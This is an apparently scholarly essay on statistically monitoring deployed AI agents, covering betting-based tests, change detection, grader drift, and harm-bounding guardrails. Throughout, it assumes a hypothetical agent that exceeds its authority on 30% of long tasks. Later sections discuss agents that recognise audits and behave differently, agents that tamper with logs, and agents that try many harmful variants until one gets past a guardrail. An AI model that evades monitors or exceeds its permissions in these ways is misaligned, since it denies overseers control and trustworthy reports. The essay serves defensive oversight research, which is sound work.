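A rejection is strong evidence that all the candidates are false, but it doesn't identify the true model. The alternative with rates of 5% and 20% would also lead the monitor to reject the list, although both rates are wrong. The monitor could add the successful alternative to its list, but should then test the new list on later tasks.

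The candidates may also be useful after a rejection. Stacking with separate weights for short and long tasks combines the same three candidates into forecasts of exactly 2% and 30%. So the monitor can correctly reject every candidate and every Bayesian mixture of them, and still get perfect forecasts by averaging the candidates differently.

With enough data, even a harmless error in a candidate leads to its rejection. If the agent overstepped on 9.8% of all tasks, whatever their length, the 10% candidate would be good enough for almost any purpose. But a sceptic who used 9.8% as her alternative would reject that candidate after about 200,000 tasks on average, and a widely used agent could complete that many quickly.

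To avoid this, the monitor can test a claim that matters for a decision, such as "the violation rate on long tasks never exceeds 15%". If the sceptic bets on an alternative rate of 30%, each violation on a long task multiplies her money by 2, and each clean long task multiplies it by 0.82. If the claim is true, she can't expect to profit, even if the rate varies from task to task. At the agent's true rate of 30%, the monitor would reject the claim after about 64 long tasks, or 320 tasks in total.

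If a model keeps failing, Albrecht and Stone suggest either changing it, for example by using a different learning method, or falling back on a default such as a worst-case strategy. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy add that people should combine p-values with other evidence before reaching a final conclusion.

When the test does not reject the candidates, the result is harder to interpret. The candidates may be adequate, the log may be too short, or the alternative may be wrong about where the candidates fail, for example by predicting fewer violations on long tasks. The agent may also never have faced the situations where it behaves differently. Before relying on a list that has passed, the monitor's operator should therefore check which alternatives the test included and which kinds of task the log contains.

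## Monitoring a deployed system for change

A list of candidate models that passes every test this month can fail next month if the provider updates the agent or customers start to send different tasks. Suppose the share of long tasks rises from 20% to 80%. The agent's violation rate is still 2% on short tasks and 30% on long ones, but its overall rate rises from 7.6% to 24.4%.

The monitor's weights don't show this change. The agent now oversteps on almost a quarter of its tasks, but of the monitor's three candidates, the 10% one is still the closest to the new overall rate. Its KL divergence is 0.086 nats per task, against 0.138 for the 50% candidate, so it keeps nearly all the weight and the monitor goes on forecasting 10%. Fixed Share, which allows the best candidate to change, wouldn't help because the best candidate is the same as before.

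### Wrong from the start or changed later

An e-process against the candidate models tests whether they fit the log, while a test for change checks whether the process has changed since the start, whether or not the candidates fit it then. Given enough data, and barring false alarms, the two tests together show whether the candidates fit poorly because the list was bad or because the system changed.

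| Situation | Test of the candidates | Test for change |
|---|---|---|
| The candidates fit and nothing changes | No rejection | No alarm |
| The candidates were always wrong and nothing changes | Rejection | No alarm |
| The candidates fit at first, then something changes | Rejection after the change | Alarm |

The monitor's 10% candidate was wrong from the start. A sceptic who bets on task length rejects it after about 64 tasks, but a test for change raises no alarm as long as the agent and the mix of tasks stay the same. The remedy for a bad list of candidates is to add better ones, whereas after a change someone has to find out what happened and perhaps roll back an update.

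A change that began before the log did will look like a bad list, because the log contains nothing earlier to compare it with.

### Six steps and the choices behind them

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes a general workflow for monitoring. With the choice of error rate and the search for the cause written out, it has six steps:

1. Choose a signal, such as the violation rate, the error of the forecasts or a quality score.
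2. Fix a baseline, which describes how the signal behaves when all is well.
3. Choose how often a false alarm is acceptable.
4. Run the monitor and raise an alarm when the signal departs persistently from the baseline.
5. Locate the change, both in time and in the part of the system where it happened.
6. Respond, for example by recalibrating the forecasts, ordering human reviews or suspending a feature.

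A broad signal detects more kinds of change than a narrow one, but it takes longer to detect the change that the narrow one was designed for. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that adapts its signal to the data. Before each observation, the monitor estimates from past data how the stream may have changed, then bets on that estimate. In one version, a language model writes yes-or-no questions about the data. In one test, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%, and the monitor learned to use a question about ambiance. It detected the change only slightly later than a monitor built with knowledge of the true change.

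The baseline must come from enough data, or the test must allow for its error. If the agent's true violation rate is 7.6%, an estimate from 100 tasks has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, so an estimate of 5% would not be unusual. A test that treated 5% as exact would raise an alarm after about 750 further tasks, even though the true rate had not changed.

The false-alarm rate can mean either the chance that the monitor ever raises a false alarm, which Ville's inequality limits, or the average number of tasks before a false alarm, called the average run length. To compare them, suppose the violation rate is 7.6% for 1,000 tasks and then rises to 24.4%. Suppose also that the monitor is given both rates and bets on this rise.

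| How the monitor bets | Guarantee if nothing changes | Tasks from the change to the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One bet that runs from the first task | At most a 1% chance of ever raising an alarm | About 760 |
| Money divided among all possible start times | At most a 1% chance of ever raising an alarm | About 140 |
| One new unit of money for every task | At least 10,000 tasks on average before a false alarm | About 70 |

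The single bet detects the change slowly because it loses about 0.097 nats per task before the change and must first win back those losses. Dividing the money among start times avoids this but leaves a smaller stake on each. Adding new money for every task is faster still, but a false alarm becomes practically certain over an unlimited run.

Zhou and colleagues use the third method, comparing each observation with a fixed set of examples from before the change. Their guarantee on the average run length holds only in the limit of a large set, although 30 examples were enough in their experiments.

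A company with many monitors also has to divide its allowed false-alarm chance among them. With 50 monitors and a total chance of 1%, each needs a threshold of 5,000 instead of 100. In the example above, this adds about 30 tasks to the delay.

### PITMonitor

Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, introduced PITMonitor in March. It watches whether a forecaster's errors keep the same pattern, and it takes its name from the probability integral transform, which turns an outcome into its predicted percentile. It works as follows:

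1. Find where the outcome falls in the forecast made for it. If the forecast gave a 90% chance to values at or below the one observed, the percentile is 0.9.
2. Rank this percentile among all percentiles so far, and rescale the rank to a number between 0 and 1, with a small random amount added to smooth out the steps. If the percentiles are independent draws from one distribution, these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
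3. Bet against an even spread. Divide the range into B bins and bet more on the bins that earlier numbers have hit most often. If c of the n earlier numbers fell in a bin, a new number in that bin multiplies the money by B(c + 1)/(n + B).
4. Divide the money among all possible start times, with a share of 1/(s(s + 1)) for a bet that starts at observation s. These shares sum to 1.
5. Raise an alarm when the total reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

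The fourth step needs almost no computation. If e is the latest multiplier and w the share reserved for a bet starting now, then

new total = e × (old total + w).

After an alarm, PITMonitor estimates when the change happened. It tries every possible date and picks the one after which the numbers are most clearly uneven.

Because PITMonitor bets on ranks, a forecaster that has always been wrong in the same way doesn't trigger an alarm. In the running example, the forecast is 10%, so we place violations at random in the top tenth of the percentiles and clean tasks at random in the rest. With the original mix of tasks, 7.6% of outcomes land in the top tenth instead of 10%, but this error is stable, so PITMonitor has nothing to detect. When long tasks become common, the share rises to 24.4% and the ranks become uneven.

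Farran tested the method on a neural network that predicts a number from synthetic data. Each of 10,000 test streams had 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after it. The table compares PITMonitor with ADWIN, an established detector that adapts the length of its comparison window.

| Kind of change | PITMonitor: detected | PITMonitor: mean delay | ADWIN: detected | ADWIN: mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
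| Sudden, affecting all inputs | 96.2% | 77 | 99.1% | 27 |
| Gradual, affecting all inputs | 96.2% | 189 | 99.1% | 27 |
| Local, then spreading in stages | 96.2% | 1,919 | 99.1% | 115 |

PITMonitor stopped monitoring after a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in all the others. ADWIN was faster and raised false alarms in only 0.9% of streams, but its guarantee covers a single window, so false alarms can accumulate over a longer run. Four of the other detectors, all on default settings, raised false alarms in more than 90% of streams.

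The estimated date of the change was off by an average of 1.2 observations for sudden changes and 6.8 for gradual ones. For changes that spread in stages, the average error was 1,839 observations, because the method tends to date the change to the strongest stage instead of the first.

A slow test can also miss a change, because as observations from after the change accumulate, new ones stop looking unusual among them and the ranks become evenly spread again. This is most serious after a long stable period, when the bets have adapted to the old pattern. PITMonitor also raises an alarm if forecasts improve. Its guarantee assumes independent percentiles, so if long tasks arrive in batches of 50 and the forecasts ignore length, an ordinary run of long batches could cause a false alarm.

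### Separating new inputs from new behaviour

PITMonitor's ranks come from conformal prediction, a method that turns any model's output into a set of plausible answers. It scores how strange each possible answer would be, for example by its distance from the model's prediction, and compares that score with the scores of past examples. The conformal p-value is the share of scores at least as large as the new one. If the examples are exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely, the set of answers with a p-value above 10% contains the true answer at least 90% of the time.

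A conformal test martingale tracks the money of a bettor who bets against exchangeability. In a simple version, each p-value p multiplies her money by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where she chooses ε from −1, 0 and 1 before seeing p. If she expects strange observations, she chooses −1, and a p-value of 0.05 then multiplies her money by 1.45. If the examples are exchangeable, she can't expect to profit.

Such a test also raises an alarm for harmless changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, who were common in the training data and whose risk is easy to predict, the inputs have changed but the model still works. The model may fail if the hospital starts to see patients much older than those in the training data, or if a new microbe makes children unusually ill.

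WATCH therefore runs two tests. One looks only at the inputs. The other looks at the outcomes as well, and when the inputs change, it reweights the past examples so that they resemble the new ones. The combination points to a cause:

- If the inputs have changed but the reweighted test stays quiet, the model can adapt and WATCH raises no alarm.
- If the inputs have changed and the reweighted test raises an alarm, the new inputs are probably too different from the old ones for reweighting to work.
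- If only the reweighted test reacts, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

WATCH responded in these ways in simulations of the three sepsis cases, averaged over 20 runs. The method relies on a good estimate of how the inputs have changed. Prinster and colleagues corrected the theory after publishing it, because earlier versions had left out an assumption.

### More long tasks, same agent

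The same reweighting shows that the change in the mix of tasks accounts for the whole rise in violations from 7.6% to 24.4%. Long tasks are now four times as common as in the old log, and short tasks a quarter as common, so the monitor can give each old long task a weight of 4 and each old short task a weight of 0.25. A typical old log of 1,000 tasks had 60 violations on long tasks and 16 on short ones. The reweighted total is 60 × 4 + 16 × 0.25 = 244 per 1,000 tasks, or 24.4%.

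Forecasts that use task length, such as those from hierarchical stacking, would have stayed accurate without this correction, so any PITMonitor alarm about them would have been false.

The forecasts still work after the change, but the company has more than three times as many violations as before and must respond. Rolling back the agent would achieve nothing. If a review costs 1 and an unreviewed violation costs 10, reviewing only long tasks is still the cheapest of the monitor's three policies, at about 840 per thousand tasks, compared with 1,000 for reviewing everything and 2,440 for reviewing nothing. However, the company must either do four times as many reviews as before or limit how many long tasks it accepts.

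A change in the mix of tasks can also hide a real deterioration. Suppose an update raises the violation rate on long tasks from 30% to 50% while their share of all tasks falls from 20% to about 12%. The overall rate stays at 7.6%, so a monitor that tracks only this rate would not detect the deterioration.

### Keeping coverage without a true model

Xie explains that exchangeability is hard to defend for a deployed language model because users adapt to its answers and providers update it. Online conformal prediction does not assume exchangeability. It adjusts its prediction sets after every outcome so that they contain the true outcome at the intended rate in the long run, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

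To miss 10% of the time, the forecaster keeps a working error level a, which starts at 0.1, and leaves out answers with a conformal p-value of a or less. After each outcome it sets

new a = old a + γ × (0.1 − miss),

where miss is 1 if the set left out the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. A miss lowers a and so widens the next set. When a falls to 0 or below, the set contains every answer and can't miss. When a rises above 1, the set is empty and must miss. So a always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

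Adding up the updates over T tasks shows, without using a probability model, that the share of misses differs from 10% by exactly the total change in a divided by γT. With γ = 0.05, the difference is at most 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 tasks.

A forecaster can meet its coverage target on average and still miss it badly on a subgroup. On the original mix of tasks, a forecaster that always gives the set containing only "no violation" covers 92.4% of outcomes, above the 90% target. But it covers 98% of short tasks and only 70% of long ones, which are the dangerous kind. A forecaster can keep a separate error level for long tasks, but the limit on how far its share of misses on them can be from the target then depends on the number of long tasks. After 200 long tasks, the gap may still be 9.5 percentage points.

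Coverage can also stay good after a change. Once 80% of tasks are long, the forecaster that ignores length can keep its 10% miss rate only by answering "either", a useless forecast, on about 59% of tasks. An operator should therefore track the size of the sets as well as their coverage.

### When the grader changes

Another language model often grades whether an agent overstepped, and its provider may update that model too. If a new version of the grader wrongly flagged 5% of clean tasks, the logged violation rate would rise from 7.6% to 12.2% even if the agent had not changed.

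*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes changes in the grader from changes in the product. The current grader repeatedly rescores a fixed set of anchors, which are old items with human labels. Since the items and their labels never change, only a change in the grader can move the gap between its scores and the human ones. One e-process tracks this gap, and another tracks the product's scores. If the anchor alarm comes first, or within a set number of items after the product alarm, the verdict is that the grader changed. Otherwise, the verdict is that the product changed.

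Li tested the anchor e-process on human-rated chatbot answers and on summaries, in streams of 1,200 items with 60 runs per condition. Li compared it with a common alternative, a z-test at the 5% level repeated on a rolling window after every new observation. When nothing had changed, the z-test raised false alarms on 75% of the chatbot streams and 67% of the summary streams, while the e-process did so on about 3%. When Li replaced the grader with a more lenient model, the e-process detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries.

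A stricter grader is a harder test for the method, because it lowers the product's scores and can set off the product alarm by mistake. Li created one by changing the grader's instructions. With a waiting period of 300 items, the method correctly identified the grader as the source of the change in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in every run on summaries.

These results are from runs with 200 anchors and one anchor rescored for every five items. With 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 items, the product alarm usually came too early. With those smaller numbers, when a change of grader was simulated on chatbot answers, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

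If the grader and the product change together, the monitor is designed to return the verdict "grader", so an operator who fixes the grader should then recheck the product. A lenient grader can also hide a real decline in the product by raising its scores.

Li also found that a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild drop in quality confined to one topic, even when it collected more strong grades. A monitor with a separate test for each topic detected the drop with the same budgets. The violation rate on long tasks needs its own test for the same reason.

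### Comparing versions and flagging single runs

When a provider announces an update, the operator can test it directly. The test in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the same prompts to the old and new versions and scores both answers, for example for toxicity. A small neural network learns from the scores on earlier prompts how to tell the versions apart, and the test uses it to bet on the next pair. If the network gives the old answer's score a value of u and the new one's a value of v, the bet multiplies the test's money by 1 + u − v. If the score distributions are the same, this factor averages 1. Dividing it by a constant slightly above 1 makes the test tolerate small differences.

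Richter and colleagues tried the version without tolerance on three small language models. They fine-tuned each model to remove its safety training and saved ten altered copies of it. For one model, Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the copies closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. It needed fewer prompts to detect copies that differed more. The false alarm rate stayed below the 5% limit for all three models.

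Because both versions answer the same prompts, a change in what users ask can't cause an alarm, so the audit would correctly raise no alarm over the monitor's extra long tasks. It detects only changes that affect the chosen score on the chosen prompts, so a toxicity audit could miss a system's new tendency to exceed its authority.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies the betting idea to a single run of an agent. It starts from a verifier, a model that scores the run after each step. From labelled past runs, it estimates how much more likely the scores so far are in a failing run than in a successful one, and it flags the run if this ratio ever passes a threshold. Ville's inequality gives the usual threshold, but its guarantee might not hold because the ratio is only an estimate. *E-valuator* instead records the highest ratio in each successful calibration run and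 sets the threshold so that few such runs exceed it.

In one question-answering test with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%, E-valuator flagged 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. Flagging every run with a raw score below 0.4 identified 84% of failing runs, but also flagged 60% of successful ones. On mathematics problems, stopping flagged runs early kept 86% of the original accuracy and used 84% of the tokens, a modest saving.

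For a false-alarm rate of 10%, E-valuator needs at least 49 successful labelled runs, and the paper recommends a few hundred. The guarantee applies to new runs that resemble them. After an update to the agent or the verifier, the operator needs new calibration data, so E-valuator complements a monitor for change but can't replace one.

### When the decline comes before the baseline

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) shows how a reasonable baseline can fail. Three language models each had 30 conversations of 100 turns that required tracking something, such as stock in several warehouses. Every turn had an exact correct answer.

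With the full conversation in context, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even in conversations where the questions never got harder. When Şenol replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy over the last 80 turns was between 65% and 71%.

The detectors needed a reference period at the start of each conversation, and the decline began during that period. Their alarm thresholds came from conversations of constant difficulty, but accuracy collapsed in those as well. In most settings, no threshold on accuracy could keep false alarms to 5%.

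Şenol also scheduled changes in difficulty. With the correct summary, the early decline disappeared, but a standard detector still caught only 6 of 18 scheduled changes for one model and 1 of 18 for another, mainly because one conversation contains too little data and settings tuned on one model didn't suit the others. If accuracy is normally 80% and the detector averages the last 20 answers, a single check can reliably detect only drops of about 24 points or more. With repeated checks, the smallest reliably detectable drop rises to 38 points, which is larger than any of the scheduled drops of 10 to 30 points. Averaging over six conversations at the same turn lowers it to 15 points.

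Other signals were misleading. An operator who monitored only the consistency of one model's answers would have been reassured, because the similarity between repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98 while accuracy fell from 61% to 8%. The model had settled on a wrong state and kept reasoning from it.

The models in this study are older and weaker than current ones, so the size of the decline may not carry over, but the problem with the baseline doesn't depend on the model. If an agent gets worse during long sessions, the monitor should take its baseline from a condition in which the agent is known to perform well, such as the first steps of many sessions.

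### Late labels, rare events and recognised tests

Most of these methods need the outcome of each task, which can take time to obtain. If the agent does 200 tasks a day and human reviewers take a week to return labels, it completes 1,400 tasks after a change before the first of them is labelled. The 70 or 140 labelled tasks that the test needs add little to this delay. A faster grader or a monitor of the inputs can give an earlier but less reliable warning.

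Late labels can also distort the log. Suppose customers report violations the same day, but reviewers confirm clean tasks only after a week. The newest labels will then be mostly violations, and a test that processes them as they arrive will raise a false alarm. The monitor should process tasks in their original order and wait until each has had time to receive either label.

With rare events, even perfect labels contain little information. Suppose the rate of serious accidents rises from one in 100,000 tasks to one in 10,000. A betting test designed for exactly this rise needs about 33,000 tasks to reach a threshold of 100, and about three accidents happen in that time. A long record without accidents is also weak evidence of a low rate. After n independent tasks without an accident, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the formula that Şenol applies to false alarms. For 1,000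 such tasks, the limit is 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tasks without an accident. Monitoring a more common warning sign, such as attempts to open forbidden files, is often better, although its rate may not track the accident rate.

Finally, an agent that recognises when it is being tested may pass every audit but behave differently in deployment. A test for change won't detect this difference if it has been there from the start, because neither the audit results nor the deployment log will change. The monitor should therefore compare audit results directly with deployment results, for the same kind of task and with the same grader. If the agent oversteps on 5% of long tasks in audits and 30% in deployment, a bet against the audit rate reaches a threshold of 100 after about 14 long tasks in deployment. This gap doesn't prove that the agent recognised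 the audits, because the real tasks may simply be harder. Mixing copies of recent real tasks into the audits helps distinguish these explanations.

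## Using the mixture to permit or block actions

Unlike tests and alarms, which use a log of what the agent has already done, a guardrail has to estimate an action's probability of harm before the agent takes it. The mixture forecast provides an estimate, but because it is a weighted average, it can be low even when a candidate model with little weight predicts a high probability of harm. Suppose one candidate has 97% of the weight and predicts a 1% chance of harm, while another has 3% of the weight and predicts a 50% chance. The mixture forecast is about 2.5%, so a guardrail with a 20% threshold permits the action.

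In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose using the most pessimistic candidate that is still plausible. They compare the candidates to a committee of experts, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A vote can overrule that expert, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is never below that expert's estimate. Because some experts are more credible than others, the guardrail first drops candidates with too little posterior weight. In the case above, it keeps both candidates, uses the 50% estimate and blocks the action.

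### The harm bound

To decide which candidates to keep, the guardrail ranks them by posterior weight. It keeps a candidate if that candidate has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. If the true process is on the list with prior weight w, and α is below δ·w, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the kept candidates,

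for every action at every step. The observations don't have to be independent, so they can depend on what the agent did earlier. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose candidate i is true, and consider 1 divided by its posterior weight. By Bayes' rule, each new observation x multiplies this number by M(x)/pᵢ(x), where M is the mixture forecast. If i is true, the factor's expected value is at most 1. The number therefore behaves like the money of a sceptic who bets against the true candidate, starting with 1/w.
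2. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this money ever reaches 1/(δ·w) is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true candidate's weight never falls below δ·w.
3. All the weights together sum to 1, so the guardrail keeps every candidate with a weight of at least α. If α is below δ·w, it always keeps the true one.
4. The highest probability of harm among the kept candidates is then at least the true one.

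The first step requires the true candidate's prior weight w to be positive, because the starting value is 1/w. If w is zero, the starting value is infinite and Ville's inequality gives no bound.

For the monitor, w is 1/3, so α = 0.01 gives about a 97% probability of protection if one of its three candidates is true. If the true candidate started with a weight of one in a million, the same protection would need an α below 3 × 10⁻⁸, and the guardrail would keep many more implausible candidates.

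Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that doesn't require ranking the candidates. This bound is the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability over all candidates, divided by δ·w. After 100 typical tasks, with δ = 3%, the bound on the chance of a violation would be 1,000%, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%.

A simpler rule for independent observations is to find the candidate with the largest product of weight and harm probability, and use that candidate's harm probability as the estimate. Once the true candidate has the most weight, another candidate can have a larger product only if it predicts more harm, so the estimate can't be lower than the true harm probability. The theorem doesn't determine how many observations it takes for the true candidate to gain the most weight.

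Keeping several candidates also helps when the log may be unreliable. Suppose one candidate predicts when harm happens and another predicts when the log records it. As long as the recording works, both predict the same log, so their relative weights never change. A guardrail with a small enough α therefore keeps both. If the first candidate counts tampering with the log as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper with it.

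### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions, called arms, with unknown rewards. There were ten arms, each with ten features that were either present or absent. An arm's average reward was the number of its features that appeared on a hidden list, and each reward varied randomly around that average. The agent started with equal weights on all 1,024 possible lists and favoured the arms with the highest expected reward.

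If a single reward exceeded a set level, the bandit exploded and the agent died. The high rewards the agent sought were therefore also the source of danger. An episode lasted at most 25 steps and also ended if the guardrail rejected every arm. The table gives the results over 10,000 episodes, with the third guardrail at two settings.

| Guardrail | Harm estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | The true theory's | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at a threshold of 10% |
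| Mixture forecast | The weighted average | No deaths at low thresholds, but frequent deaths at higher ones |
| Kept candidates, α near 0 | The highest of many | Few deaths and little reward |
| Kept candidates, α near 1 | The highest of a few | Frequent deaths, with more reward until early deaths reduced it |
| Largest product | That of the candidate with the largest product | About as cautious as α near 0 |

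With α in the middle of its range, the guardrail performed much like the mixture forecast, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse, which is disappointing given that it is the more complicated rule. The theorem also offers no protection at those settings, because each list starts with a weight of about 0.001 and α has to be below that. As α approached zero, the guardrail rejected almost everything.

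The guardrail also underestimated harm more often for some actions than for others. At large values of α, it overestimated harm more often overall than the theorem requires, but this was due to the less dangerous arms. It usually underestimated harm for arms with a true harm probability of 50%.

The true list was always among the 1,024 candidates, so the experiment doesn't test misspecification.

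### The guardrail in the running example

Suppose the company installs a guardrail with α = 0.01 and a harm threshold of 20% after people have supervised the agent for 100 tasks. In about 78% of runs, only the 10% candidate remains. In almost all the others, the 1% candidate remains, either alone or with the 10% candidate. The highest estimate in these runs is therefore at most 10%, so the guardrail permits every task, including long ones, on which the agent oversteps 30% of the time.

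No value of α fixes this, because a smaller α only delays the guardrail's switch from blocking every task to permitting every task. While the guardrail keeps the 50% candidate, it blocks every task, short or long. The evidence against that candidate grows by about 0.42 nats per task, so the guardrail typically drops it after about 11 tasks at α = 0.01, or about 33 at α = 0.000001, and permits everything from then on.

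The failure can also last long after the danger becomes common. If customers send only long tasks after the first hundred, new entries in the log have to outweigh about 42 nats of earlier evidence against the 50% candidate. That candidate typically returns to the kept set after about 520 long tasks, by which time the agent has committed about 160 violations.

Using separate weights for short and long tasks solves the problem in this example, as it did for a guardrail based on the mixture forecast. After 100 tasks, the 50% candidate is still plausible for long tasks, so the guardrail blocks them and permits short ones.

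### Why the nearest candidate can't replace the true one

Bengio and colleagues remark that, for independent data, their convergence result can be adapted to a list of models that omits the true one. As Berk showed, the posterior weight then concentrates on the models with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. This is correct, but it preserves only the first half of the argument, the convergence of the posterior.

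The second half compares harm probabilities. The cautious estimate is at least as high as the estimate of the candidate with the most weight. If that is the true candidate, its estimate is the true probability, so the cautious estimate is not too low. A nearest candidate's estimate, however, can be far below the true probability in one context even if the candidate predicts the log well on average.

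Keeping separate weights for each context doesn't remove the gap. If the agent oversteps on 25% of long tasks instead of 30%, the divergence on those tasks is 0.092 nats for the 10% candidate and 0.131 for the 50% candidate, so the weight for long tasks concentrates on the 10% candidate. With a threshold of 20%, the guardrail will eventually permit tasks whose true risk is 25%. It correctly blocked them at 30% only because the nearest candidate was higher than the true risk.

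### What remains without the true theory

A forum essay, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that misspecification voids the guarantee entirely, without leaving even an approximate version. It adds that the assumption that the list contains the truth can't be checked independently, because checking it would require showing that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was meant to solve. The essay still calls the theorem genuine and the gap tractable in principle, and cites the Bernstein–von Mises theorem and robust Bayesian methods as partial results.

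I think the essay is right about the theorem as stated, and the running example supports this. The partial results the essay mentions don't help much, because they mostly describe where the posterior settles, and the problem is what the guardrail infers from that. But there are better remedies, and the claim that nothing remains is too strong.

The proof extends to a false candidate that stays close to the truth. Suppose a candidate has prior weight w and its total log loss never exceeds the truth's by more than c nats. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior weight never falls below δ·w·e^(−c). If α is smaller than this bound, the guardrail keeps the candidate, so the guardrail's estimate is never below the candidate's.

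A candidate that learns the rates from the log can stay that close over many tasks, unlike one with constant rates. Over 800 short and 200 long tasks, the log loss of Laplace's rule with separate counts is at most 12 nats higher than that of any pair of constant rates, on any sequence. With 10% of the prior weight and δ = 5%, the learner is guaranteed to be among the candidates the guardrail checks if α is below 3 × 10⁻⁸. In practice, α rarely needs to be that small. If 6 of the first 20 long tasks end in violations, the learner estimates the rate at 32%. It typically has most of the weight by then, so the guardrail blocks long tasks even at α = 0.01. The estimate can still be too low early on, and the remedy fails if the log omits task length.

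Testing the whole list can show that it doesn't contain the true model, but can't confirm that it does. In the example, a sceptic with a good alternative would typically reject all three candidates before the guardrail goes into service.

Bengio and colleagues also list theories that explain only part of the world as an open problem. Burgess and Cohen's partial models are meant to address this problem.

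### Safety relative to the posterior

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, apply a guardrail to a different danger, that the predictor itself might pursue goals. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, estimates the probabilities of statements in ordinary language. Its training data records most text as "this person said X" rather than as the fact X, so that the system treats human goals as something to explain rather than imitate. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. The surrounding software withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm too much, compared with giving no answer.

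The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If all possible predictors are grouped by their training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, and C limits how much training can raise that share. The argument that R is tiny is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and the argument that C is modest is that nothing in training rewards those errors. Neither number can be calculated in practice. Searching for dangerous predictors could show that R is too large but can't prove that it is small.

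The theorem measures danger with the Bayesian posterior, not the true probabilities. A predictor that exactly matched the monitor's posterior would forecast 10% for long tasks, although the true rate is 30%. It would be honest in the paper's sense, and the harm calculation would use the same 10%. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge this and leave harm from honest mistakes outside the theorem's scope.

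Their separate argument for accuracy assumes that the class contains a correct model of the world, which they support by allowing models of any length in language, mathematics or code. They also assume that a guarded system using the exact posterior would be safe. This assumption has to cover the whole deployment because many small risks can add up. The result therefore addresses deception by the predictor but not misspecification.

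### Deferring to a mentor

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor, human or AI, when it faces something new. The agent maximises reward using a mixture over all computable environments. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a reward as low as −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent could, by its own estimate, lose far more from a novel plan than it could gain. Whenever the value it expects from its best plan falls to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the next action.

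With L = 99, an agent that otherwise expects the maximum reward defers once it assigns a 2% probability to receiving −99 from then on. Mentors also take over at random to explore, though less and less often. This exploration lets the agent learn to do about as well as its best mentor.

The safety result concerns any event that a short program can recognise. If the shortest such program has K bits, and L is at least 2^(K + C) for some constant C, the agent never causes the event before a mentor has. Ebtekar and Cohen assume that the true environment is in the mixture, with weight w, and use this to limit how often the agent defers for safety. The expected number of such steps, over an endless run, is at most

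L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w),

where γ is the discount factor. With L = 99, γ = 0.99 and a weight of one in a million, the limit is about 137,000 steps.

The proof of the safety result relies on the mixture containing programs that turn pessimistic after any simple new event, and it doesn't use w. So if the truth were missing from the mixture, the agent would lose its guarantees of good performance and infrequent deferral, but it would still avoid being the first to cause a simple new event. I think this is a better failure than the harm bound's, where the guardrail can permit everything if the truth is missing.

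However, each extra bit needed to describe the event doubles the required L, and so doubles the limit on deferrals. The agent can't distinguish harmful novelty from useful novelty, so it can't achieve any simply described outcome that its mentors never would. The mentors must be safe, and the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions. The ideal agent is also uncomputable, so any real version must approximate it.

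### Planners that find the model's mistakes

Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, studies how such an approximation affects an agent that plans with it. A learned model can be very close to the ideal mixture on average over the training data and still be wrong about actions that the data rarely includes. A planner searches for the actions the model rates most highly, so it may choose one that the model has overrated.

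In one of Suwandi's examples, an agent makes a series of choices between two actions. One series succeeds 25% of the time, but the learned model predicts 75%. Every other series succeeds half of the time, as the model predicts. The planner therefore chooses the bad series every time. With 20 choices, random training behaviour reaches that series about once in a million episodes, so the error adds less than a millionth of a bit to the training loss.

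The true environment is still in the mixture and only the approximation is wrong, so this is not misspecification. It also goes beyond the problem that Li and Teng found for passive forecasters, where the average error can be small even though the error on a rare process is large. Here the error can be large on a rare action even when the process is common, and if both are rare, the two effects can multiply.

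A guardrail faces the same pressure from an agent that searches for permitted actions. If the guardrail has a one in a thousand chance of missing each harmful action, independently of the others, an agent that tries a thousand harmful variants has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

Suwandi derives a safety margin for mentor deferral. If the learned model's probabilities for any event are wrong by at most b, raising the deferral threshold by (L + 1)·b ensures that the approximate agent defers whenever the ideal one would. With L = 99, the threshold rises from −1 to 0 if b = 1%, and to 1 if b = 2%, which is the maximum possible value, so the agent always defers.

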